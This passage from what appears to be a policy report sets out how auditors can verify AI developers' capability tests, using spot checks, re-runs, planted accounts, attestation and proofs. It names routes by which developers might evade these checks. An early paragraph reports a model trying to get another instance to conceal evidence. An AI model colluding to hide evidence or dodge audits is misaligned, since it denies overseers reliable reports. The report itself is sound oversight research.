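The statement refers to logs because AI agents do much of the engineering work at AI companies. If an agent runs the test and records a fault in a file that no employee reads, a clause covering only what staff noticed would still be true. Requiring numbers prevents vague exceptions such as "some instances may have experienced technical issues". When Anthropic scanned the environments it had used to train Opus 4.6 for bad incentives, the scan failed on 4% of them. Anthropic told METR this privately, and added that people had checked the unscanned environments. A good entry should contain roughly this information, although here the auditor would publish it. In the running example, 4% would be 120 instances.

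The schedule also needs to distinguish missing results from negative ones. METR (2026) found, in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A developer would make the same error if it counted crashed copies as unflagged. A developer could also hide one serious exception among 400 trivial ones, and sorting the entries by the number of instances affected would expose it only if it affected many. Financial auditors face a related problem and ask management to attach a list of the errors it has chosen not to correct and to state that it considers them immaterial. An auditor of AI systems could ask for the same, but should judge for itself which exceptions matter.

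A long list of incidents needn't count against the developer. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another instance to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that the company had detected and reported them.

> If anyone who worked on the test reports a possible error in these statements, the developer will tell the auditor within five working days and correct or confirm the statement within 20. The auditor may publish both the original and the correction.

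In this version, the deadline runs from the first report of an error. If it ran from the day the developer "discovered" the error, the company could postpone it by investigating slowly. The developer might still discourage staff from putting doubts in writing, so employees should also be able to write to the auditor directly. The deadlines look achievable, since METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on February 25, 2026, and received a revised risk report on March 3. METR then published both its original and updated reviews, so readers could see what had changed.

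The agreement must give the auditor the right to publish its conclusions. OpenAI could legally block publication of any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that its conclusions did not change as a result of OpenAI's review. Under such terms, a developer could correct an error privately and leave the wrong figure in public. The duty to correct a published result should last at least until the result expires.

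> [Name and title] signs for the developer. The signatory has authority over the team that ran the test, has asked everyone listed in Schedule F whether these statements are true and complete, and has attached every answer that was not an unqualified yes.

The signing officer must have authority over the team, which stops the company from choosing a junior employee to take the blame. The officer must also ask the required questions, so that even a senior signer knows something about the test. But the officer could ask them in a way that makes "yes" the only comfortable answer, which is similar to METR's concern about the follow-up to Anthropic's survey. The auditor should therefore interview some of the people in Schedule F privately, preferably before they see the final statement. The developer could also leave the most critical engineer off the schedule, so the auditor should compare the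 schedule with the access records for the test.

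## Spot checks on reported results

An auditor with a full set of signed statements still has to decide which to verify. In a spot check, a randomly chosen part of what the developer reported is independently verified. In the running example, the developer's totals come from 3,000 scores, one for each instance. An auditor could check some of these scores in four ways.

| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
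|---|---|---|---|
| Observed re-run | Frozen copies, computing time, staff on site | Weakened settings, selective reruns, invented scores | Copies the developer altered before the first run |
| Transcript inspection | Complete records and permission to read them | Miscounting, crashes scored as failures, blocked answers | A weakened instance whose records are genuine |
| Planted accounts | Realistic customers, months of preparation | Instances missing from the list | Customers the auditor can't imitate |
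| Model-identity test | Answers from the tested copy and from the live service | A substituted model | A filter that affects only the auditor's tasks |

### How many scores to check

Suppose the developer reports N scores, k of them are false, and the auditor checks n chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false score is

P(detect) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all n checks happen to land on true scores. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of detection when N is 3,000.

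| False scores | Checks needed | Share of the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29 | 1% |
| 30 | 284 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,895 | 63% |
| 1 | 2,850 | 95% |

Hiding a few dangerous cases is therefore the hardest fraud to catch. It may also be the most tempting, because a developer that found three dangerous instances has to falsify only three scores to report none. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) reach the same conclusion about random audits in general. If an auditor checks each item with a 10% probability, the chance of missing every bad item is 90% when there is only one and less than 1% when there are fifty.

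Nuclear inspectors use the same formula. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency plans its checks around the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, use the example of a pond of 2,500 fuel assemblies that hold about 2 kg of plutonium each. A thief would have to empty four assemblies or take a little from many more, so the inspectors never have to plan for a single defect. The inspectors also use a shortcut, n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/k)), where β is the acceptable chance of missing every defect. It overstates the number of checks by at most three.

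An auditor of AI systems has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. One instance that can break into a hospital's network might cause serious harm, so the auditor would like to plan for k = 1, which means checking nearly everything.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false score. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a paper on searches for nuclear warheads, shows that in small samples only the product of two numbers matters: the share of items inspected and the chance of detecting a violation when inspecting it. If a check detects a false score only half the time, the auditor's 284 checks have about a 77% chance of catching any of 30 false scores, instead of 95%. At that same rate, if only three scores are false, an auditor who checks all 3,000 still has a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

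As with the list of instances, the developer must commit to its records before a public random number selects which ones to check. Here it does so by hashing each instance's score, settings and transcripts. Karamuk and colleagues propose registering the hashes with several independent servers and failing the audit if the data holder can't produce a selected item.

A developer could still register several versions of the same records and show the auditor only the one with the most favorable sample. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor checks a 10% sample, a single attempt escapes detection 35% of the time, but at least one of five attempts does so 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues address this by having the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance and having the servers accept only one registration under that name.

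### Re-running part of the test under observation

In an observed re-run, the developer's engineers repeat the test on the selected instances while the auditor's staff watch. Repeating it on the 284 instances takes 284,000 attempts, almost a tenth of the computing used for the original test. The observers can check the harness against its agreed hash, read the time limits, confirm that the filters are off and watch the scores appear. They don't need to see any customer's files.

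The re-run should produce higher scores if the developer halved the time limit in the original run, or ran each instance five times and kept the lowest result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, adds in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that replication often exposes honest errors in the original tests. Assessors rarely repeat everything, and usually choose results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often hard to achieve.

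A re-run won't reveal that the developer altered the copies before the first run, since both runs will give the same low score. Observers also see only what appears on a screen, so the developer could display one program while running another. Hardware attestation is meant to verify which program is actually running.

A customer who deletes their memories will expect the frozen copy to be deleted too, and the auditor then can't repeat the test on that copy. The best precaution is to draw the sample within a day or two of the original run. The auditor can also compare the number of missing copies with the normal rate of deletion. If 1% of customers delete their memories in that time, about three copies out of 284 should be missing, so forty would need an explanation.

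### Why an honest re-run can give a different score

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same instance can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If an instance's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, as in the earlier example, the gap between two honest runs has a standard deviation of about 7 tasks. About one pair of runs in 20 then differs by more than 14 tasks. Among 284 honest re-runs, the auditor should expect about 14 gaps that large.

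Small differences in a single instance are hard to establish. Suppose an instance passes 20% of its trials in the first run, and the auditor wants to know whether its true rate is really 28%. To have an 80% chance of telling those rates apart at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 440 trials on each side:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 0.08² ≈ 440

If each of the test's 200 tasks counts as one trial, the chance is less than half. The formula treats the trials as independent. Repeating identical tasks reduces the number somewhat, because an instance always solves some tasks and never solves others.

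Pooling the re-runs makes small shifts much easier to detect, because luck moves the average gap across 284 instances by only about 0.4 tasks. If a shorter time limit had lowered each score by two tasks, the re-runs would clearly show it. The auditor and developer could agree on two tolerances, for example to investigate if the average score rises by more than 1.5 tasks or if any single score rises by more than 25. With the second rule, luck alone would trigger an investigation in about 6% of honest audits. The rules would catch a developer that reported 20 for an instance that really solves 72, if the draw selected it, but not one that reported 55 for an instance that really solves 62, even though that report puts the instance below the line of 60.

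Selecting results near a threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, makes chance variation a bigger problem. If the threshold is 60 tasks, an instance that solves 58 on average has a better than one-in-three chance of reaching it in a new run, so some instances will cross the threshold even if the developer did everything correctly.

Changes to the instance or the test can produce larger gaps between results than chance does. A live instance gains memories every day, and developers update its underlying model. Testers also revise their methods. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page about a set of very hard mathematics problems, records that Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching the old one.

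*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI changed several published scores for GPT-6 Astra and competing models within hours of the launch. Astra's reported rate of fabricated facts went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. But the harness can make a much larger difference. Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with a powerful harness and 63% with the standard one.

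Re-runs therefore have to start from frozen copies with identical settings. The developer should also store each attempt's seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so that a re-run can repeat those choices. The answers can still differ, because servers handle many requests together, which slightly changes how they round numbers, and a single different word early in an attempt can change everything after it. Handling one response at a time with software that always calculates in the same order can prevent this. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, used this method to get identical results down to the last bit when scoring existing text. Running 284,000 hacking attempts that way would be slow, so most audits would still need to accept some difference between the original and repeated results.

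### When outsiders got a different number for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the FrontierMath problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Luck is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors given that one test had 180 problems and the other had 290.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have reported a higher score because it used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing per problem, or ran an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI gave another reason, that the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness.

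ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI benchmark, saw a similar drop. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview of o3 scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models and that customers couldn't get the preview's level of computing. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

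These explanations are all plausible, but outsiders couldn't tell how much each contributed because they had no access to the preview or to OpenAI's harness. The auditor of the 3,000 instances would be in the same position if the developer kept no frozen copies.

The gap may have arisen because OpenAI's harness drew out more ability than Epoch's. A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, for which *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of over 32% with Epoch's 11%. In tests of dangerous skills such as hacking, an outsider with a weaker harness than the developer's could get a low score and wrongly confirm a false report of low ability.

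Incomplete re-runs can mislead in the opposite direction. When ARC Prize tried o3 at its highest setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Answers that arrived early were more often correct, so the group left the result off its leaderboard. If observers of a hacking test left after the first few hours, they might see mostly the easy successes and conclude that the developer had understated the score.

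### Inspecting stored transcripts

Re-scoring transcripts avoids the randomness that complicates re-runs, because the auditor's scoring program should give the same score each time it processes the same transcript. If the developer reported 55 solved tasks for an instance whose transcripts show 62, re-scoring will reveal the discrepancy, but an observed re-run probably wouldn't. A program can also re-score all 3,000 instances inside the developer's systems without anyone reading a customer's files.

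In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest problems. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch could re-grade the stored answers, and it found that five configurations of OpenAI's models had answered correctly. The other was in the wording of the problem, which made the stored answers useless, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%.

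People still need to read some transcripts to see why attempts failed. Epoch disclosed that when it tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of 290 problems failed because of connection errors even after at least ten retries, and that it marked them as incorrect. A developer that wanted a low hacking score could count connection errors as failures without disclosing it, and a reader of the transcripts would find network errors where the developer had reported failed attacks. Readers could also find blocked answers, missing tools and attempts that ended too soon, and could judge whether the developer had disallowed successes fairly.

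The 284 selected instances produced 284,000 transcripts, and one person spending five minutes on each would need about six weeks to read 1% of them. Many transcripts may also quote customers' files, so the auditor needs consent, a way to remove private details, or a reviewer whom both sides trust with them. Removing details can hide evidence, such as a password that an instance found in a customer's notes.

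A genuine transcript doesn't prove that the instance tried its best or that the developer tested the right copy. A developer could also falsify transcripts by running a weaker model and filing the records under the customer's code, or by asking an AI system to write convincing transcripts of failed attempts. Hashing each transcript as the attempt ends prevents later editing, but it doesn't prevent either kind of falsification. The auditor can check the transcripts for inconsistencies with other records, such as the computing logs, and use the stored seeds to repeat some attempts.

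### Planted accounts

A planted account looks ordinary, but the auditor set it up and knows its true state. The auditor might open 200 accounts months before the test and use them to hold conversations, upload files, connect mailboxes and fine-tune a few models. Once the developer has frozen its list of instances, the auditor names the accounts and asks to see their entries. If the developer had secretly left a random 30% of instances off the list, there would be a 3% chance that ten planted accounts were all on it.

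The other checks start from the developer's list, so they can't find entries missing from it. Transcripts from planted accounts also contain no data from real customers, so the auditor can read them in full.

Planted accounts are less useful for checking scores. Each has a 0.3% chance of being among the 3,000 sampled, so 200 accounts would contribute fewer than one on average. The auditor could instead ask the developer to test 250 extra instances, 50 of them planted and the others chosen at random. Customers would need a way to look up their own codes so that the auditor could include its accounts without revealing to the developer which ones they are.

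The auditor's accounts have to pass as ordinary customers. Two hundred customers who joined in the same week, paid with related cards and wrote in the same style would be easy to spot. A developer that recognised them could treat them correctly and cheat on the rest, which would falsely reassure the auditor.

The closest published work is about resellers, companies that sell access to other companies' models and sometimes substitute cheaper ones. Auditors pose as customers and ask questions that help identify the model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a simple text classifier recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. A dishonest reseller could send the recognised questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. But the classifier caught no factual fill-in-the-blank questions at first,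 and only 40% after seeing one example.

Even an undetected planted account may not behave like a real one. Tian also found that earlier conversation changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. When he asked an open model, Gemma, for a random digit, it gave 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases after eight turns of conversation. The difference may be much larger between a customer's instance with three years of memories and a planted account with three months of scripted chat, and the auditor has no real history to compare with its scripts.

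Cost also limits realism. At $20 a month, subscriptions for 200 personal accounts would cost $48,000 a year, not including pay for the people who write the conversations. The most heavily adapted instances are the hardest to imitate, because a business account might require a registered company, a signed contract and believable training data.

The developer would also have to agree in general terms to let the auditor plant invented customers, since these may break its rules. It would know that some accounts were planted but not which ones, and this could deter cheating even if the auditor planted only a few.

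### Testing whether the tested model is the one customers use

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered a different model from the one it released to the public, an "experimental chat version" that it had optimised for conversation. Researchers found this in Meta's fine print, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

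The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. LMArena also added the public version to its rankings. That version came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta told The Verge it experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected, and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules didn't specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality people saw on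 implementations that still needed stabilising.

In a later interview, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said more bluntly that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on LMArena's overall leaderboard. Advertising only the best of many variants can inflate a score in the same way as reporting only the best of several runs.

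Statistical tests can sometimes detect when one model has been substituted for another, without relying on contract terms. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from a known model with a sample from the service in question to test whether both could have come from the same source. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compared 16 models in all 240 ordered pairs and could distinguish complete substitution from honest service.

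Partial substitution, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* scores each answer by how unlikely its words are under the claimed model, compared with text that the model would typically write. Honest providers may use different randomness settings or add their own instructions, which tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore adjusts for a common shift, then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the level expected for the claimed model. It flags the provider if this count is higher than honest settings would produce.

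In 13 of 16 settings, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in requests and took a few minutes of computing. But in one setting, it had no power to detect 10% substitution by an older model of the same family. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so the developer would have to run it for a closed model.

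Many of these tests assume that a model answers in much the same way whatever came before, but adapted instances break that assumption. Tian used a standard equality test to compare nine genuine models' answers after long histories with their answers in fresh conversations. The test wrongly rejected each model at least 55% of the time. Substitutes can also become harder to spot, because a model that continues another's conversation tends to copy the earlier model's style. One classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek took over a conversation from Claude Sonnet.

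Tian addresses this problem by giving the genuine model the same history and message several times, then checking where the suspect answer ranks among the genuine model's answers. If the service is running the genuine model, every rank is equally likely. After four messages, the test caught 81% of substitutions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The comparison answers from Claude Sonnet cost about $0.45.

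An auditor could use the same method to compare a live instance with its frozen copy. The developer controls both, so the auditor needs a live instance of its own. The auditor could plant an account, send it ordinary messages, ask the developer to run the same messages on the frozen copy, and rank the answers. The instance and its copy must have the same memories and settings, or the test will flag an honest developer.

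A match would show only that the copy and the live instance answer ordinary messages the same way. If the developer had added a filter for the auditor's 200 hacking tasks, neither set of answers would change. The auditor could include a few hacking questions, but then the developer might recognise the planted account.

### Concentrating the checks where they matter

A few false scores are hard to find at random, so the auditor can weight the spot checks by risk, as it could the original draw. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) develops the theory of such weighting for security inspections. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 sampled instances are riskier because they were heavily adapted, crashed during the test or needed a rerun. The table compares two ways of using 284 checks when three scores are false.

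| Plan | Chance of detection if all three are among the 300 | Chance if all three are among the other 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 284 chosen from the whole sample | 26% | 26% |
| 189 from the 300, 95 from the rest | 95% | 10% |

If the auditor has guessed the risky group correctly, 189 checks focused on that group are as effective as 1,895 untargeted checks. Reported scores are a poor guide to risk because a developer that falsifies a score can choose an ordinary number. The extent of the customer's adaptation is a better guide, provided the developer recorded it before the run. A developer that knows how the auditor selects checks can still concentrate its cheating among the 2,700 outside the risky group, so the auditor can keep the exact weights secret until the developer has finalized its records. Even a 10% chance of detection may deter a developer if the fine is large enough.

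Using quick checks widely also reduces the number of slow ones needed. Krieger and colleagues combine three instruments in their plan for the fuel pond. The first takes three seconds per assembly but detects only a complete loss of fuel, the second takes a minute and detects a loss of 30%, and the third takes seven minutes and can detect a single missing pin. For a 90% chance of detection, an experienced inspector would use them on 172, 543 and 379 assemblies respectively, which would take about 53 hours. Using the third on all 1,094 assemblies would take about 128 hours.

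An auditor could similarly have a program re-score the transcripts of all 3,000 instances, have people read a few thousand transcripts, and limit observed re-runs to 284 instances weighted towards the risky group. Planted accounts would test the list separately. A developer could still pass all of these checks if it altered three instances before freezing them and kept the altered versions in service until the audit ended. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, only the highest assurance level rules out serious deception, and the paper considers that level not yet feasible.

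## Technical proof that the specified test was run

Spot checks cover only part of a run, while technical records can cover all three million attempts. These records replace some of the developer's promises with evidence that an auditor can check. Hashes and signed logs take few resources to produce but prove little about what ran. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs prove much more, but they take more resources.

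### Hashes and signed logs

Before the run, the auditor can commit to its tasks, harness and scoring rule by publishing a hash of them, as the developer does with its list of instances. The hash doesn't reveal their contents. Short entries need a long random number added before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise find them by hashing every possible value and checking for a match. A score on 200 tasks, for example, has only 201 possible values.

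The developer can combine a million entries into one published hash by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To show a customer that their instance is on the list, the developer sends about 20 hashes, which the customer's software uses to recalculate the published hash. An ordinary computer can build the whole tree in a few minutes at most. The tree proves that the list the developer shows today is the list it fixed earlier, but not that anyone ran the test.

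A signed log also records the order of events. The developer signs an entry when each attempt starts and another when it ends, and every entry includes the hash of the previous one. If the developer later deletes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match the copy the auditor holds. If the developer abandons a run because it dislikes the early scores, the log will contain attempts that started and never finished. Six million entries of 300 bytes each would take up about 2 gigabytes. The developer could still run the test on another machine that keeps no log. It could also give the auditor and the regulator different logs, so the two should compare the latest hashes they received.

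### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, the evidence about which program ran comes from the processor instead of the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe roughly these steps:

1. As a secure enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software that it loads.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
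3. The auditor checks the signature, checks that the message contains a random number it has just supplied (so the message can't be an old one), and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. If everything matches, the auditor sends its encrypted questions and the developer sends its encrypted model.

The auditor can work out the expected hashes only if the same source code always produces an identical program. Otherwise, the auditor knows that some fixed program ran, but not which one. It also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips.

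*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a protocol for testing AI models. The developer may first compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a message linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. A fresh enclave then runs the auditor's code on the model and publishes a single aggregate result in a public log, along with the hashes of the model, code and questions. When customers use the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs each answer together with the audit result.

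The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers. The enclaves couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models, so the model ran on ordinary processors, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

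| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processors, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between ordinary processors without an enclave and the GPU. If each of the three million attempts in the running example used 30,000 tokens, the test would cost about $5.2 million at the enclave's price and $108,000 at the GPU's. Most of the difference comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to about five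 times.

The signed message about compression proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. Some of the 7.5-point difference in MMLU accuracy probably comes from compression, so an auditor could underestimate an instance's capabilities by testing a compressed copy.

The protocol also needs changes to cover instances with memory. It starts each customer's session in a fresh enclave with no stored data, so that nothing can leak between sessions, but an assistant with memory depends on stored data. If the protocol hashed only the weights, all customers who share those weights would appear to be using the audited model, whatever their memories contained. The enclave would also have to hash each memory file, and that hash would change with every new memory.

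### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite through PySyft, and Singapore's AI safety institute then did the same. AVERI used prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

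According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. As in PySyft's 2024 pilot, code runs only after both sides approve it. A developer can't read the questions outside the enclave, so it can't secretly rerun the auditor's test and choose the lowest score.

The small pilot used one of Google's lighter models on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and Trask and colleagues published neither the number of prompts nor the scores. They put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a study by Nvidia rather than a measurement of their own. If that figure holds for customers' instances, the main expense will be staff time for legal agreements and code review, which they still consider the bottleneck. The largest models need many linked GPUs, a setup the team plans to try next.

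The auditor also had to trust Google more than the design intends. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all the code. Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the hardware attestation.

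An enclave is meant to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, as long as the provider isn't colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, the developer and part of the verification system. That may be acceptable when the main concern is leaked questions. It is a bigger problem when the auditor suspects the developer wants a low score, because code the auditor can't read could contain a filter that blocks hacking tasks, and the hashes would still match.

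Scoring would also have to change. AVERI could read Gemini's answers, but answers from customers' instances might quote private files, so a program inside the enclave would have to score them and release only the totals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check the model's calculation mathematically instead of trusting a chip. The developer converts the calculation into a very large set of equations that only a correct calculation satisfies. The auditor's software then checks a short proof that the equations hold, which does not reveal the model's weights.

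*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model evaluations. The developer runs the test as usual, then creates a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the model's weights. The developer can publish all the proofs, which reveals the answers, or combine them into one that reveals only the final score. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from a model whose weights have the same hash. Customers don't have to wait for these proofs to get their answers, because the developer can create them afterward.

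In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. Generating a proof for a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes, although checking it took less than three seconds. Language models needed a separate proof for every token they generated. Researchers have made rapid progress since then, as the table shows.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
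| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that proving with zkLLM took 249 times as long as running the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proving every attempt in the running example would cost about $1.4 million for a 32-billion-weight model.

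Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. If a developer's instances share the same weights and each attempt produces one proof, the developer would reach that number after testing 20 of the 3,000 instances with 1,000 attempts each.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg, who built the competing system, points out several limits. Anthropic measured it on passages of 1,024 tokens, while a hacking attempt might need 30,000. By default, each proof covers only one token. An optional setting covers a whole reply, but the proof is still valid if the developer cuts the reply short. A developer could therefore lower its hacking score by stopping every attempt early. FlashProve can also serve only a limited number of batches before the weights need a new commitment. *FlashProve-Next* (2026)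 describes a design without this limit that needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight.

These proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the usual one. Sable and FlashProve use a version of the model that works only in whole numbers, which avoids the rounding differences that complicate re-runs. Sable's version of one model picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time on one set of texts. Its versions of two other models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Small differences may matter more in a long hacking attempt. The developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version too.

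Some researchers reduce the computation needed by proving only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only sampled layers of a model and has been run on a model with 70 billion weights, though only once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a calculation that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove on the same 7-billion-weight model. But it relies on weaker assumptions and reveals some of the weights.

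A complete proof of the model's calculations still doesn't cover the tools the model uses. If a test checks whether an instance can break into a simulated server, the result depends on what the server did, and the developer would have to prove that too. South and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with tests in which a model writes code that then has to run. An enclave can run the simulated server alongside the model, so hardware attestation is probably more practical for a hacking test today.

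### Whether the inputs are genuine

Even a flawless proof covers only what happens after the developer supplies the memory files. Suppose a proof shows that the agreed program ran on 3,000 files and flagged none of the instances. It would be equally valid if the developer had asked an AI system to write all 3,000 files about invented customers who discuss only recipes, or had used real files but deleted every memory about network security.

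| What the proof doesn't show | Further link | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The memory files are the customers' real files | The service logs a hash of each file whenever it changes, and customers check their own | Few customers check, or they can't see the whole file |
| A fine-tuned model came from the customer's training | A proof of the training, and the customer's signature on a hash of the data | The customer trained a second model elsewhere |
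| No instance is missing from the list | The service runs only instances on the published list | The developer runs a second service without this rule |
| The harness drew out the instances' full ability | Outside review, and test instances of known skill | The review and the test instances miss some kinds of skill |

Logging the hashes as memories change forces a dishonest developer to falsify files before it knows which instances the draw will select. Customers' checks then make large-scale falsification risky. If 1% of customers check their files' hashes and the developer has altered 300 of the 3,000 files, there is a 95% chance that at least one affected customer will notice. If it has altered only three, the chance is 3%. To calculate the hash, customers need a full copy of their memory file, not just a summary like ChatGPT's.

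The developer could create a stronger link by running the live service in enclaves that sign every change to a customer's memory. The test would then accept only files with a valid signature. This would protect customers who never check anything, but the developer would need enclaves for its whole service, not just for the audit.

For fine-tuned instances, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that connect a model to its training data. In one setting, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Overhead varies widely between systems. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured VeriLoRA, another system for proving fine-tuning, at 5,000 to 11,100 times the plain computation.

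The service needs to enforce the list of instances. If its enclaves load only instances whose hashes are in the published Merkle tree, leaving a dangerous instance off the list would also cut off the customer who uses it. Planted accounts can test whether this rule works, and billing records can show whether some customers are using a different service.

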